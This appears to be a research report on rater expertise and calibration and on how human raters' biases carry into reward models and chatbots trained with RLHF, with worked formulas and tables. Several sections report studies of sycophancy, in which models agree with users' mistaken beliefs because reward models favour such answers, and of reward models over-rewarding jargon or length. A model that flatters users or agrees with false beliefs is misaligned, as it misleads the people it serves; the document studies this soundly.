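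Even fast feedback doesn't help people who ignore it. Wright and colleagues cite a study of blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week but were no better calibrated than other people about how often certain hands occur. The researchers thought the dealers had no reason to pay attention. Weather forecasters have a reason because people use their forecasts, and their calibration is excellent.

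### Pilots who rated the risks lower

Experts have given lower risk ratings than lay people in several fields, including toxicology and nuclear waste. But in a 1985 study of 30 activities and technologies, 15 experts rated 26 of them riskier than any of three lay groups did. Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed nine such comparisons in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. Many of the studies hadn't measured accuracy, and the groups often differed in age, sex or education as well as expertise.

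*Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) avoided some of these problems by comparing 36 Turkish helicopter pilots with 28 candidates from the same military academy and aviation school. All were men. The pilots had flown 2,412 hours on average and the candidates 55. Each man rated 13 kinds of incident from 0 (no risk) to 100 (maximum risk).

The candidates gave significantly higher ratings to five incidents:

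| Incident | Pilots | Candidates | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric system failure | 29.6 | 49.8 | 0% |
| Birdstrike | 30.3 | 46.3 | 0% |
| Lightning strike | 48.5 | 68.9 | 0% |
| Hydraulic system failure | 49.4 | 60.2 | 7.4% |
| Main rotor blade failure | 60.4 | 76.9 | 2.5% |

With 13 comparisons, some differences could arise by chance, and only the one for electric system failures would stay significant after a strict correction. The pattern is still informative, because three of the five incidents had never occurred in the records. The pilots' ratings also correlated better with the real frequencies than the candidates' did (an average of 0.29 against −0.04).

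The pilots gave higher average ratings than the candidates to only four incidents, including power loss and a broken tail rotor shaft, and these differences could easily be chance. The pilots' averages ran from about 30 to 81, and the candidates' from 46 to 82. Experience seems to have widened the range mostly at the bottom, as pilots learned which incidents they could stop worrying about. Thomson and colleagues suspect that training had the opposite effect, because instructors discuss rare and common incidents about equally, which makes the rare ones easy to recall.

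None of these differences is a signed error. A rating of 48.5 for lightning doesn't mean a 48.5% chance of being struck, so accident records can't show that it should have been 20. The pilots also considered severity. Among incidents of equal frequency, they gave higher ratings to those more likely to cause injury or death (an average partial correlation of 0.43). This is a reasonable way to think about risk, but it means two people can agree on the probability and still give very different ratings.

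### Experts' intervals

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested whether experts' greater knowledge makes their ranges contain the truth more often. The participants were 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Everyone answered 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry. For each, they gave a low and a high value and were supposed to be 90% sure that the truth lay between them.

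The students were the experts on the university and the professionals on IT. This is a better design than most comparisons of junior and senior raters, because each group served as experts on one topic and novices on the other. The professionals were older and more often male, but that can't easily explain why they did relatively better on one set of questions and worse on the other.

Whether an interval contains the truth, which the researchers call a hit, depends on two things:

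1. The error is the distance between the middle of the interval and the true value.
2. The width is the high value minus the low value.
3. The interval is a hit if the error is no more than half the width.
4. A smaller error therefore makes a hit more likely, and a smaller width makes it less likely.

Suppose the true value is 40%. A novice answers 44% to 76%. The midpoint is 20 points too high and the interval extends only 16 points on each side, so it misses the true value. An expert answers 42% to 58%. The midpoint is only 10 points too high, but the interval now extends only 8 points on each side, so it misses too. If the expert had kept the novice's width, the interval would have run from 34% to 66% and contained the true value.

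This is roughly what happened when the questions asked for percentages:

| Type of question | Experts' error | Experts' width | Experts' hit rate | Novices' hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | Smaller | Narrower | 44% | 41% |
| Quantities | Smaller | No clear difference | 43% | 36% |

The experts' intervals were better centred than the novices' but also narrower, which cancelled most of the advantage. On percentages, the difference in hit rates could be due to chance. On quantities, such as the number of people employed in IT, the experts' intervals were no narrower than the novices', so the experts got more hits. McKenzie and colleagues think this was an exception. The true answers to the IT questions averaged over 27 billion, and students may have found it hard to make their ranges wide enough. Still, experts had a modest advantage in half of the experiment, though both groups'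 hit rates were far below 90%.

This study measures error as an absolute distance, which discards the sign, so the results can't show whether experts or novices guessed too high. They do show that greater knowledge doesn't always come with better calibration, and that hit rates alone would not have revealed what the experts were good at.

Other professionals have done about as badly. Slovic and colleagues mention seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none did. If their errors were independent, seven well-calibrated engineers would all miss only once in 128 times. But they were all judging the same embankment, so one unusual property of the clay could have misled them all.

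The effect of experience on overconfidence varies. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study of exchange rates in which professionals and amateurs had similar hit rates, and another in which graduate students of finance were more overconfident about share prices than undergraduates. Auditors did much better, with 93% of true values inside their 98% intervals, but the researchers had first trained them in probability.

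In a second experiment, 136 students predicted the results for the percentage questions. They correctly predicted that experts would give narrower intervals and get closer to the answer, but they expected those intervals to contain the truth 75% of the time, when the real figure was 44%. One plausible reason is that people can see at once that a narrow interval is informative, but they have to check many intervals against the correct answers to learn how often they miss the truth.

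### Feeling like an expert

In the studies discussed so far, people had to work out the probabilities themselves. Baars and Goedde-Menke (2022), in *Ignorance illusion in decisions under risk*, told people the exact probabilities and found that how expert they felt still affected how they used those probabilities.

In one experiment, 297 students in Germany had chances to win 100 units of experimental money in a ticket lottery, at roulette or at craps, a dice game that few Germans know. For each gamble, the students named the sure payment they would accept instead. They also rated their own expertise in each game. Expertise could not help them, since the probabilities were given and the games were pure luck.

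The table shows the median sure payment. The payment would equal the number at the top of the column for someone who simply multiplied the prize by the probability.

| Chance of winning 100 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated non-experts | 5 | 10 | 12 | 40 | 85 | 90 | 96 |
| Self-rated experts | 3 | 6 | 11 | 40 | 90 | 95 | 99 |

The non-experts overestimated small chances and underestimated large ones. At 5% they were 5 units too high, and at 95% they were 5 too low. Averaged over all seven columns, their medians were only 0.3 units too low and the experts' were 0.6 too high, so the non-experts would look slightly better by average signed error.

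Baars and Goedde-Menke summarise the distortion with a standard formula for the weight w that a person gives to a probability p:

w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The lower γ is, the more the person overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. The median γ was about 0.7 for self-rated non-experts and 0.85 for self-rated experts. With these values, non-experts treat a 1% chance as 5.4% and a 99% chance as 96.1%, while experts treat them as 2.6% and 98.0%.

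People who consider themselves experts might also be better with numbers, so the researchers compared each student's choices across the three games. The same student distorted probabilities more in the games they felt less expert in, though the effect was small. Self-ratings were more closely related to the distortion than scores on factual questions about the games were.

A second experiment, with 101 people and only roulette, tested whether instructions could change this. One group was told that the outcomes didn't depend on expertise and that expertise shouldn't affect their answers. Baars and Goedde-Menke report that the difference between self-rated experts and non-experts disappeared in this group. But at a 5% chance of winning, non-experts named a median sure payment of 5 and experts named 8, the reverse of the usual pattern. Telling people to disregard expertise seems to have made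 non-experts more accurate about small chances and experts less accurate.

These are choices about money, so they measure how people act on a probability, not what they think it is. They also concern how expert people think they are, not their years of experience. But they show that a newcomer with the same information as a veteran might use it differently.

### Forecasts without an outcome

The errors described above were all measured against a death rate, a true answer or a stated probability. Forecasts have no such reference yet. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and the general public. One question was when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median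 answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

The experts' date (2030) is two years later than the superforecasters' (2028), but that gap doesn't show whether either date is too early or too late. If AI reaches the milestone in 2027, both dates are too late, the experts' by three years and the superforecasters' by one. If that happens in 2029, the experts' date is a year too late and the superforecasters' a year too early. If it happens in 2031, both are too early.

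The panel also predicted the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The median predictions were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, but on May 8, during the survey, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median was therefore already too low. The experts and superforecasters can have erred in opposite directions only if the final figure falls between 3.4 and 3.5 hours. Because the record doubled in under three weeks, it seems much more likely that all three groups guessed too low.

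Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are harder to score. The survey defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs. Assuming it comes before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panel agrees that it exists, so a panel that was slow to recognise it would make its own late forecasts more likely to be scored as correct.

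A single outcome is also weak evidence of bias. Both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The signed error will be −20 points if it does and +80 if it doesn't. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes one of these errors every time they say 80%, so only the average error over many forecasts can reveal bias.

Before outcomes are known, researchers can check whether a person's probabilities are consistent, for example whether the chances of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. This check is useful, but consistent judgments can still be wrong. Wright and colleagues compare them to a metre rule that is really 99 cm long. In two of their earlier studies, people whose probabilities were more consistent weren't better calibrated.

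### What carries over to ratings of AI

Raters who train language models rarely need to state a probability, because developers mostly ask them for scores or comparisons. The probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula come from the model, not the raters. Like the pilots' ratings, the 0–100 harm scores in the previous section could combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they weren't probabilities either.

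We therefore can't apply the size of these errors to ratings of AI answers. A 44% hit rate for intervals doesn't predict how often an expert will choose the worse of two answers, and the physicians' overestimates don't imply that doctors will overrate the danger of AI answers.

The errors could still matter when an answer contains a probability. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that a drug causes a serious complication in 1 in 10,000 patients. A doctor who has treated several such patients may think this figure is too low and prefer an answer that says 1 in 500. A lay rater who has never heard of the complication may accept the figure, or may overestimate the risk, as people do with other rare dangers. It is unclear which group would lean further towards the higher figure, but developers could test this with pairs of answers that differ only in the number.

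The point about feedback probably carries over more directly. Wright and colleagues describe a waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly, gives them poor service and then gets the bad tips he expected. A rater who flags an answer as dangerous may be in a similar position. If the developer trains the model to stop giving such answers, nobody finds out whether they would have harmed users, and the rater can work for years without learning that they flagged too many.

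## Whether reward models inherit the raters' errors

An error in people's ratings affects a chatbot only if it remains after the reward model is fitted and the chatbot is trained with that model. Some errors disappear during these two steps, and others grow.

### Which errors can survive

Suppose a rater's score for an answer is

score = v + s + w·x + noise

Here v is the answer's true value, s is the rater's severity or leniency, x is how much the answer has of some feature, such as length, and w is the rater's lean toward that feature. A rater who scores everything 0.5 too low has an s of −0.5. When the same rater compares answers A and B, s cancels but the lean remains, so the difference in scores is (v_A − v_B) + w(x_A − x_B) plus noise.

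A reward model trained on absolute scores keeps both errors. With enough data it predicts the average score, v + s + w·x, so s lowers every reward by 0.5, and w·x still adds reward for answers with more of the feature.

| Error in the ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons | Reward model trained on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Every score 0.5 too low | No effect | Every reward 0.5 too low |
| Lean toward a feature | Extra reward for the feature | Extra reward for the feature |
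| Independent noise | Smaller gaps between rewards | Averages out with enough data |

Noise shrinks the gaps in the comparison format because it moves raters' choices closer to 50%.

Automated essay scoring gives some evidence for the right-hand column. In *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, Wind used ratings from a large writing assessment and concluded that if the training ratings contain rater effects such as severity, the automated scores may replicate them. Essay-scoring programs grade essays rather than AI output, but like some reward models, they learn from absolute scores.

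A reward model that inherits uniform severity from its raters may not pass it on to the chatbot. Training multiplies each answer's weight by e^(r/τ), or e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β = 1/τ is the strength of optimisation. Lowering every reward by 0.5 therefore multiplies every answer's weight by e^(−0.5β). This factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, so a uniformly harsh group of raters would produce the same chatbot as an accurate one.

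Severity does matter if developers use the absolute level of a score, for instance by discarding every answer below 4 or blocking every answer that a harm classifier flags. It also matters if different raters score the answers to one prompt, as in the earlier example of a junior and a senior. The limits of the scale can also shrink the gap between two answers. If a lenient rater adds 0.6 to answers worth 4.2 and 4.9 on a scale that stops at 5, the scores become 4.8 and 5, and the gap falls from 0.7 to 0.2.

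A lean toward a feature is the more serious problem because it survives in both formats and also affects the chatbot.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when a bias among raters becomes a bias in the reward. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. A mixed pair has one answer of each kind.

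Their mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, taken over all mixed pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and data are unlimited, the sign of B settles which kind of answer gets the higher average reward:

1. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for each mixed pair equal the agreeing answer's reward minus the correcting answer's reward.
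2. The average of the log-odds is B, by definition.
3. The average of the reward differences is the agreeing answers' mean reward minus the correcting answers' mean reward.
4. B therefore equals the gap between the two mean rewards, and has the same sign.

The same derivation would apply if answers were divided into long and short, or smooth and original, instead of by agreement, so it can be extended to rater expertise. If juniors have a positive B for some feature and seniors have a negative one, a reward model fitted to one group's choices will reward the feature, and a model fitted to the other's will penalize it. The theory doesn't give the values of B, which have to be measured for each group and feature.

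### When the majority's favourite gets less reward

B can be negative even if raters choose the agreeing answer most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are harmless flattery, and each beats a correction 60% of the time. The tenth endorses something dangerous and wins only 1% of the time. Overall, raters choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the harmless answers and −4.60 for the dangerous one, so

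B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09

The rare, heavy losses outweigh the many mild wins, so agreeing answers get a lower reward on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any overall win rate below 100% for the agreeing answers.

This is a reason for caution about the tilts calculated earlier for readers of literary texts, because they came from overall shares such as the general readers' 57%. If those readers mildly preferred most AI excerpts but strongly disliked a few, their B would be below the +0.30 in the table and could be negative.

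The Bradley–Terry model may also fit the raters' choices badly. In one example from the paper, raters choose answer b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% of the time, and c over b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of rewards can reproduce them. With the example's fourth answer included, B is +0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07.

Shapira and colleagues show how far such a misfit can distort the result:

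reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average difference between the raters' actual choice probabilities on mixed pairs and those the reward model predicts, and all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90%, a B of 0.30 guarantees a positive gap only when the average difference is below 2.7 percentage points, though the gap may still be positive when the difference is larger.

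### How training amplifies the gap

If we take the general readers' 57% preference at face value and assume it produces a reward gap of about 0.30, training multiplies the odds of the favoured kind of text by e^(0.30β). With β = 5, that factor is e^1.5, or about 4.5. A language model that starts out writing the favoured and unfavoured kinds equally often would then write the favoured kind about 82% of the time.

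The same calculation for readers with creative writing degrees, whose tilt was −1.01, goes the other way:

| Strength of optimisation | Share of AI-style text, general readers (gap +0.30) | Share of AI-style text, trained writers (gap −1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 57% | 27% |
| β = 2 | 65% | 12% |
| β = 5 | 82% | 0.6% |

At β = 1, the language model writes AI-style text exactly as often as the raters chose it. When β is above 1, the model favours the raters' preferred kind of text more strongly than they did. These idealised calculations assume that all texts of one kind have the same reward.

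The effect also depends on how often the starting model writes the favoured kind of text. If it does so 1% of the time, the same gap and β = 5 raise that to only 4%. According to Shapira and colleagues, this is why a model that is already confident of a fact, whatever the user believes, should show almost no added sycophancy.

Stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of change. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 3. The agreeing answers have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3. If the two kinds of answer start out equally common, training with β = 0.5 raises the share of agreeing answers to 55%. Training with β = 2 lowers it to 15%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few corrections with a reward of 3. The gap in average reward reliably predicts the direction of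 change only when optimisation is weak.

A bias can matter even if only a minority of raters have it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers raters whose judgment shifts under stress, but its arithmetic applies equally to inexperience. If a fifth of the labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall share moves from 50% to 53%. That gives a reward gap of 0.12, and with β = 5 the favoured kind would rise to about 65%. The 15 points and the one fifth are the paper's illustrative figures, and nobody has measured either for novice raters.

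### Rewards for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

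Answers that corrected the user had the higher average reward on most prompts, but on roughly 30–40%, answers that agreed with the user's mistake did. On those prompts, the reward models would push a chatbot toward repeating the mistake.

Instructions to support the user may also make an answer sound warmer or more certain, and the researchers didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the tilt could come from these features rather than from agreement.

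Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N favours high-scoring answers more strongly. With N = 10, an answer that scores higher than 90% of the model's answers becomes about four times as likely as without selection, while one with a middling score becomes about 50 times less likely. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the tilt, which they had measured on another model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative one.

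This supports the link from reward to behaviour. The experiment didn't measure B among the people whose comparisons trained the reward models, so only the theorem supports the link from raters to reward.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because they like answers that match their own beliefs, so a rater who shares the user's misconception will choose the answer that agrees with it. They predict from this that people who write the prompts themselves will produce more sycophantic rewards than independent raters. The explanation may also apply to expertise. If it is right, lay raters should have a higher B than specialists on questions where lay people are often mistaken. No one has tested either prediction.

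### Expert and crowd labels for the same answers

Testing whether experts' and novices' labels would produce different reward models requires both groups to label the same answers. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to train reward models, describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

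*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares experts' labels with crowdworkers'. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so the main analysis covers only the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these items, counting ties as labels, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

Jha calls 9.2% a floor because the items on which each group agrees internally are probably easier than the rest. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the reversal rate ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one settles a split between two raters. Treating every split as a tie gives the 2.5%, which is essentially the same 265 or so reversals behind the 9.2%, divided by a larger total.

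The reversals don't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. Suppose the groups were identical, and on every item each rater had an 82% chance of choosing the more popular answer:

1. Two raters both choose the popular answer 67.2% of the time (0.82²) and both choose the other 3.2% of the time (0.18²).
2. Two such pairs of raters are both unanimous on 49.7% of items (0.705²).
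3. They are unanimous for opposite answers on 4.4% of items (2 × 0.672 × 0.032).
4. Opposite winners therefore make up about 9% of the items with two unanimous pairs.

Noise alone could produce Jha's figure. Comparing two pairs of crowdworkers would show how many reversals to expect from noise, but MultiPref has only one pair per item. Jha also doesn't report which features the two groups favoured, so the reversals can't show whether expertise shifts preferences in a particular direction.

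The ranking of the six AI models was the same with either group's labels, but this is less reassuring than it appears. Switching from experts to the crowd changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that this pair had a 38% chance of swapping places, and that at least one model would move in 28% of repeated samples. With the same shifts and more closely spaced models, the chance of at least one model moving would be 86% for a ranking of ten and over 99.9% for a ranking of twenty.

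The ranking of six models also stayed the same in a similar comparison on another dataset, MT-Bench. Its creators and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items.

A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so errors that cancel in an average win rate can still affect it. Jha conjectures that reward models would inherit the differences between groups but didn't train any. Instead, the study asked three AI judges to compare the MultiPref answers, and all three agreed more often with the crowd:

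| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 |

The table excludes the 24% to 45% of items on which the judges reversed their choice when the two answers swapped positions. With those items included, the differences shrink to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three confidence intervals touch zero. An earlier run of the second judge on half as many items gave a difference of 3.2 points, which could have been due to chance. The judges probably lean slightly toward the crowd, but three models from two companies are too few to generalise from.

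One possible cause is that developers trained these judges on crowdworkers' preferences and the judges inherited the lean from them. Jha raises this idea but couldn't test it without knowing what data the developers had used.

Disagreement between raters doesn't make a reward model neutral, either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes reward models trained on the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets and tested on 500 unseen examples from each. The models predicted similar reward differences whether raters disagreed or agreed, even when the training data included every rater's label. If a reward model learned a separate reward for each answer, an even split between raters would lead to equal rewards. But it has to generalise from features that recur across thousands of answers, so it may give a clearly higher reward to whichever answer in a disputed pair has the features raters usually prefer.

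### Biases that match the training data

Studies of known biases can test inheritance without dividing raters by experience. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined four reward models and 2,500 comparisons from their training data. People had chosen an answer 65.5% of the time when it alone in the pair used a structure such as a list, and 54.4% of the time when it alone used jargon.

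The answers may have differed in other ways, so these figures don't show that people like lists or jargon for their own sake. The researchers therefore rewrote answers to add more of one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared the reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people.

The reward models and people both often chose answers with lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of these pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs, because the reward models chose the jargon-heavy version far more often than people did. A slight preference for jargon in the training data had apparently become a strong one in the reward models. Across five features, having more of the feature correlated negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

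If this also happens with biases linked to rater experience, a reward model trained on novices' choices could be more biased than the novices themselves. It could also reward a feature that novices don't like if that feature often accompanies one they like.

Changing the training data gives better evidence of causation. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on new comparisons in which the losing answer had one of the five features. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vague answers and 17.1 for jargon. It rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, where the models had not favored these features more than people did and the extra training overcorrected them.

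Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) found a similar overcorrection for length. They tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordier version of the correct one. The oldest model was more likely to choose the correct answer over the wrong one when the correct answer was wordy, while several newer models were less likely to. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the usual preference for long answers, and seem to have produced a preference for short ones. The reward models also differ in design, so the data may not explain the whole reversal.

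All five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they began by admitting uncertainty. Fein and colleagues didn't trace this bias to any group of raters, but researchers could look for it separately in novices' and experts' labels.

### Values that come from pretraining

A reward model's bias can come from sources other than its raters. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on vast amounts of text, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward model can inherit value biases from that training.

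Researchers scored every word or word fragment in the reward models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had compared two reward models that the same developer trained on the same human preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom". Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower.

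To confirm the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. About 100,000 comparisons from a different dataset largely removed it. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons, and a pair that other researchers trained with a different method still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000.

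These tests used mostly one-word answers and two broad kinds of value, so they don't show how much pretraining affects a preference for, say, long medical explanations. Still, they mean we can't safely infer raters' preferences from a reward model's bias. If a reward model trained on senior doctors' labels favours cautious answers, the doctors may have preferred caution, or the underlying language model may have leaned that way before anyone collected a rating.

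The two explanations are compatible. In the same experiments, preference data moved the reward models away from their starting points, and more data usually moved them further. Reward models should therefore inherit the least from raters when developers have few labels, as is often the case when the raters are expensive experts.

### The missing test

A direct test would be to train one reward model on junior raters' labels and another on senior raters' labels, using the same answers and the same starting model. Any difference between the two models' biases would then come from the labels or from chance variation in training. Literature searches found no study that does this.

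The closest experiment on expertise is about hate speech on Twitter, not AI output. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) had feminist and anti-racism activists, as experts, and crowdworkers, as amateurs, label the same 6,909 tweets. The amateurs' majority vote marked about 26% as racist, sexist or both, while the experts marked about 15%. Waseem then trained separate classifiers on the two sets of labels.

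With the best combinations of features, the classifiers trained on expert labels had an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 91.2, against 83.9 for those trained on amateur labels. But Waseem tested each classifier against labels from the same group that had supplied its training labels. A program that marked every tweet as harmless would score 77.8 on the expert labels and 70.8 on the amateur ones, because the experts flagged fewer tweets. That 7-point gap is nearly as large as the 7.3-point gap between the classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about whose labels are easier to learn. It also doesn't show whether the amateur-trained classifier flagged more tweets, which would indicate that it had inherited the amateurs' over-flagging.

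The nearest equivalent study of AI output divides raters by demographic group. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts. They trained separate language models on different groups' ratings, using direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model. They repeated the experiment with seven starting models.

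In two comparisons, training on the stricter group's ratings improved the models more. Men rated the answers about 18% less toxic than women did, and training on women's ratings improved the models' toxicity results by 3.4 percentage points more than training on men's. Conservatives rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and training on liberals' ratings improved emotional awareness by 5.0 points more than training on conservatives'.

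These results fit the idea that models inherit differences between groups of raters, but the evidence is imperfect. Each person rated only five answers, and each answer had about three raters, so the groups' models probably learned partly from different answers. Members of the same group also often disagreed. If the comparisons used for training came from within one group, a uniform difference in severity would have cancelled out, so for the models to inherit a difference, the groups must have differed in which answers they marked down, or by how much.

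A medical experiment tested the effect of labels more cleanly, though it didn't compare raters. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes training two copies of a language model that differed only in the labels that determined their rewards. One copy learned from a medical benchmark's original labels, and the other from labels that the researchers had recomputed. On 50 test questions labelled by physicians, the first copy averaged 38.4% accuracy late in training and the second averaged 51.9%. Errors in the labels clearly carried over to the trained model. But the rewards came straight from the labels, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when a reward model generalises from people's preferences.

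MultiPref already has most of what a direct test needs. ResponseRank's experiments drew one of the four labels for each comparison at random, which mixes experts with crowdworkers. Researchers could instead train a separate reward model on each group's labels. Each group would have about 15,000 usable labels if ties are as common in both as they are overall (26%). That may be too few to overcome the starting model's biases, but if both reward models start from the same language model, those biases should affect both similarly and mostly cancel in a comparison. However, the result would show the effect of a graduate degree, not of years spent rating.

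## Whether pooling junior and senior raters cancels their errors

If juniors score too high and seniors too low, a developer might hope to get the right score by averaging the two. The hope depends on five premises:

1. Juniors and seniors err in opposite directions.
2. They do so on the same items.
3. The pool has the right proportion of each, so that the errors balance.
4. Raters judge independently.
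5. The developer averages their ratings.

If all five are true, the errors cancel arithmetically. Arbuzov simulates a similar case, in which a team has two types of people and each type favours applicants of its own type. When the hiring panel has equal numbers of both types, their preferences cancel. But the simulation makes both types' preferences equally strong, and real raters' errors may not be.

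### Estimates on opposite sides of the truth

*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) introduced the term "bracketing" for two estimates that fall on different sides of the truth. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig) gives an example where the true value is 100. If one judge says 110 and another says 120, their errors are 10 and 20. Their average, 115, is off by 15, which is no better than picking one of the judges at random. If the second judge says 80 instead, the errors are still 10 and 20, but the average is 95, off by only 5.

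The average of two judges' estimates is more accurate than the typical judge if the estimates ever fall on opposite sides of the truth, and otherwise does no worse. Larrick and Soll found that people often don't realise this and expect the average to be only as accurate as the typical judge.

Adding juniors is harder to justify for a developer who already has senior raters, because the pooled ratings must be more accurate than the seniors' alone. Herzog and Hertwig derive when the equally weighted average of two estimates is more accurate than the first estimate. If the two err in opposite directions, the second's error must be less than three times the first's. If they err in the same direction, the second's error must be smaller than the first's. For example, if seniors are 0.1 too low and juniors 0.6 too high, the average is 0.25 too high, so the developer would do better to use the seniors'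 ratings alone.

Bracketing can also be rare. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, and two students' estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date only 17.6% of the time. The figure would have been 50% if their errors had been independent and equally likely to be too early or too late. Averaging with another student still reduced a person's error by about 7%.

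A junior and a senior may bracket the truth, with one rating too high and the other too low, more often than two similar students. But noise also produces bracketing, so frequent bracketing doesn't prove that the groups have opposite biases. In the invented example from the start of the report, juniors have a bias of +0.6, seniors have a bias of −0.4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8. If the noise is normally distributed, a junior and a senior bracket the true value about 60% of the time. If the seniors' bias were +0.2, they would still bracket it about 45% of the time, but the average of many such raters would be too high.

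### Choosing the mix

If a share p of the ratings comes from juniors, the average rating has a bias of

pooled bias = p × (junior bias) + (1 − p) × (senior bias)

The bias of the pooled ratings always lies between the two groups' biases, so it can be zero only if those biases have opposite signs or one of them is zero.

| Share of juniors | Juniors +0.6, seniors −0.4 | Juniors +0.6, seniors +0.2 |
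|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| 20% | −0.20 | +0.28 |
| 40% | 0 | +0.36 |
| 50% | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| 80% | +0.40 | +0.52 |
| 100% | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Juniors and seniors have opposite biases, so their errors balance when juniors make up 40% of the pool. Equal numbers leave a bias of +0.1 because the juniors' errors are larger. The developer doesn't need to hit 40% exactly, since any pool with some juniors but fewer than 80% has a smaller bias than the seniors alone.

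The right mix changes as people learn. If juniors start with a bias of +0.6 and seniors with a bias of −0.4, their errors cancel in a pool with 40% juniors. If a few months of practice then halve the juniors' bias to +0.3, the same pool's average rating is 0.12 too low, and the errors cancel at 57% juniors instead. The developer also has to know both biases to find the right mix, and with that knowledge could correct each group's ratings directly.

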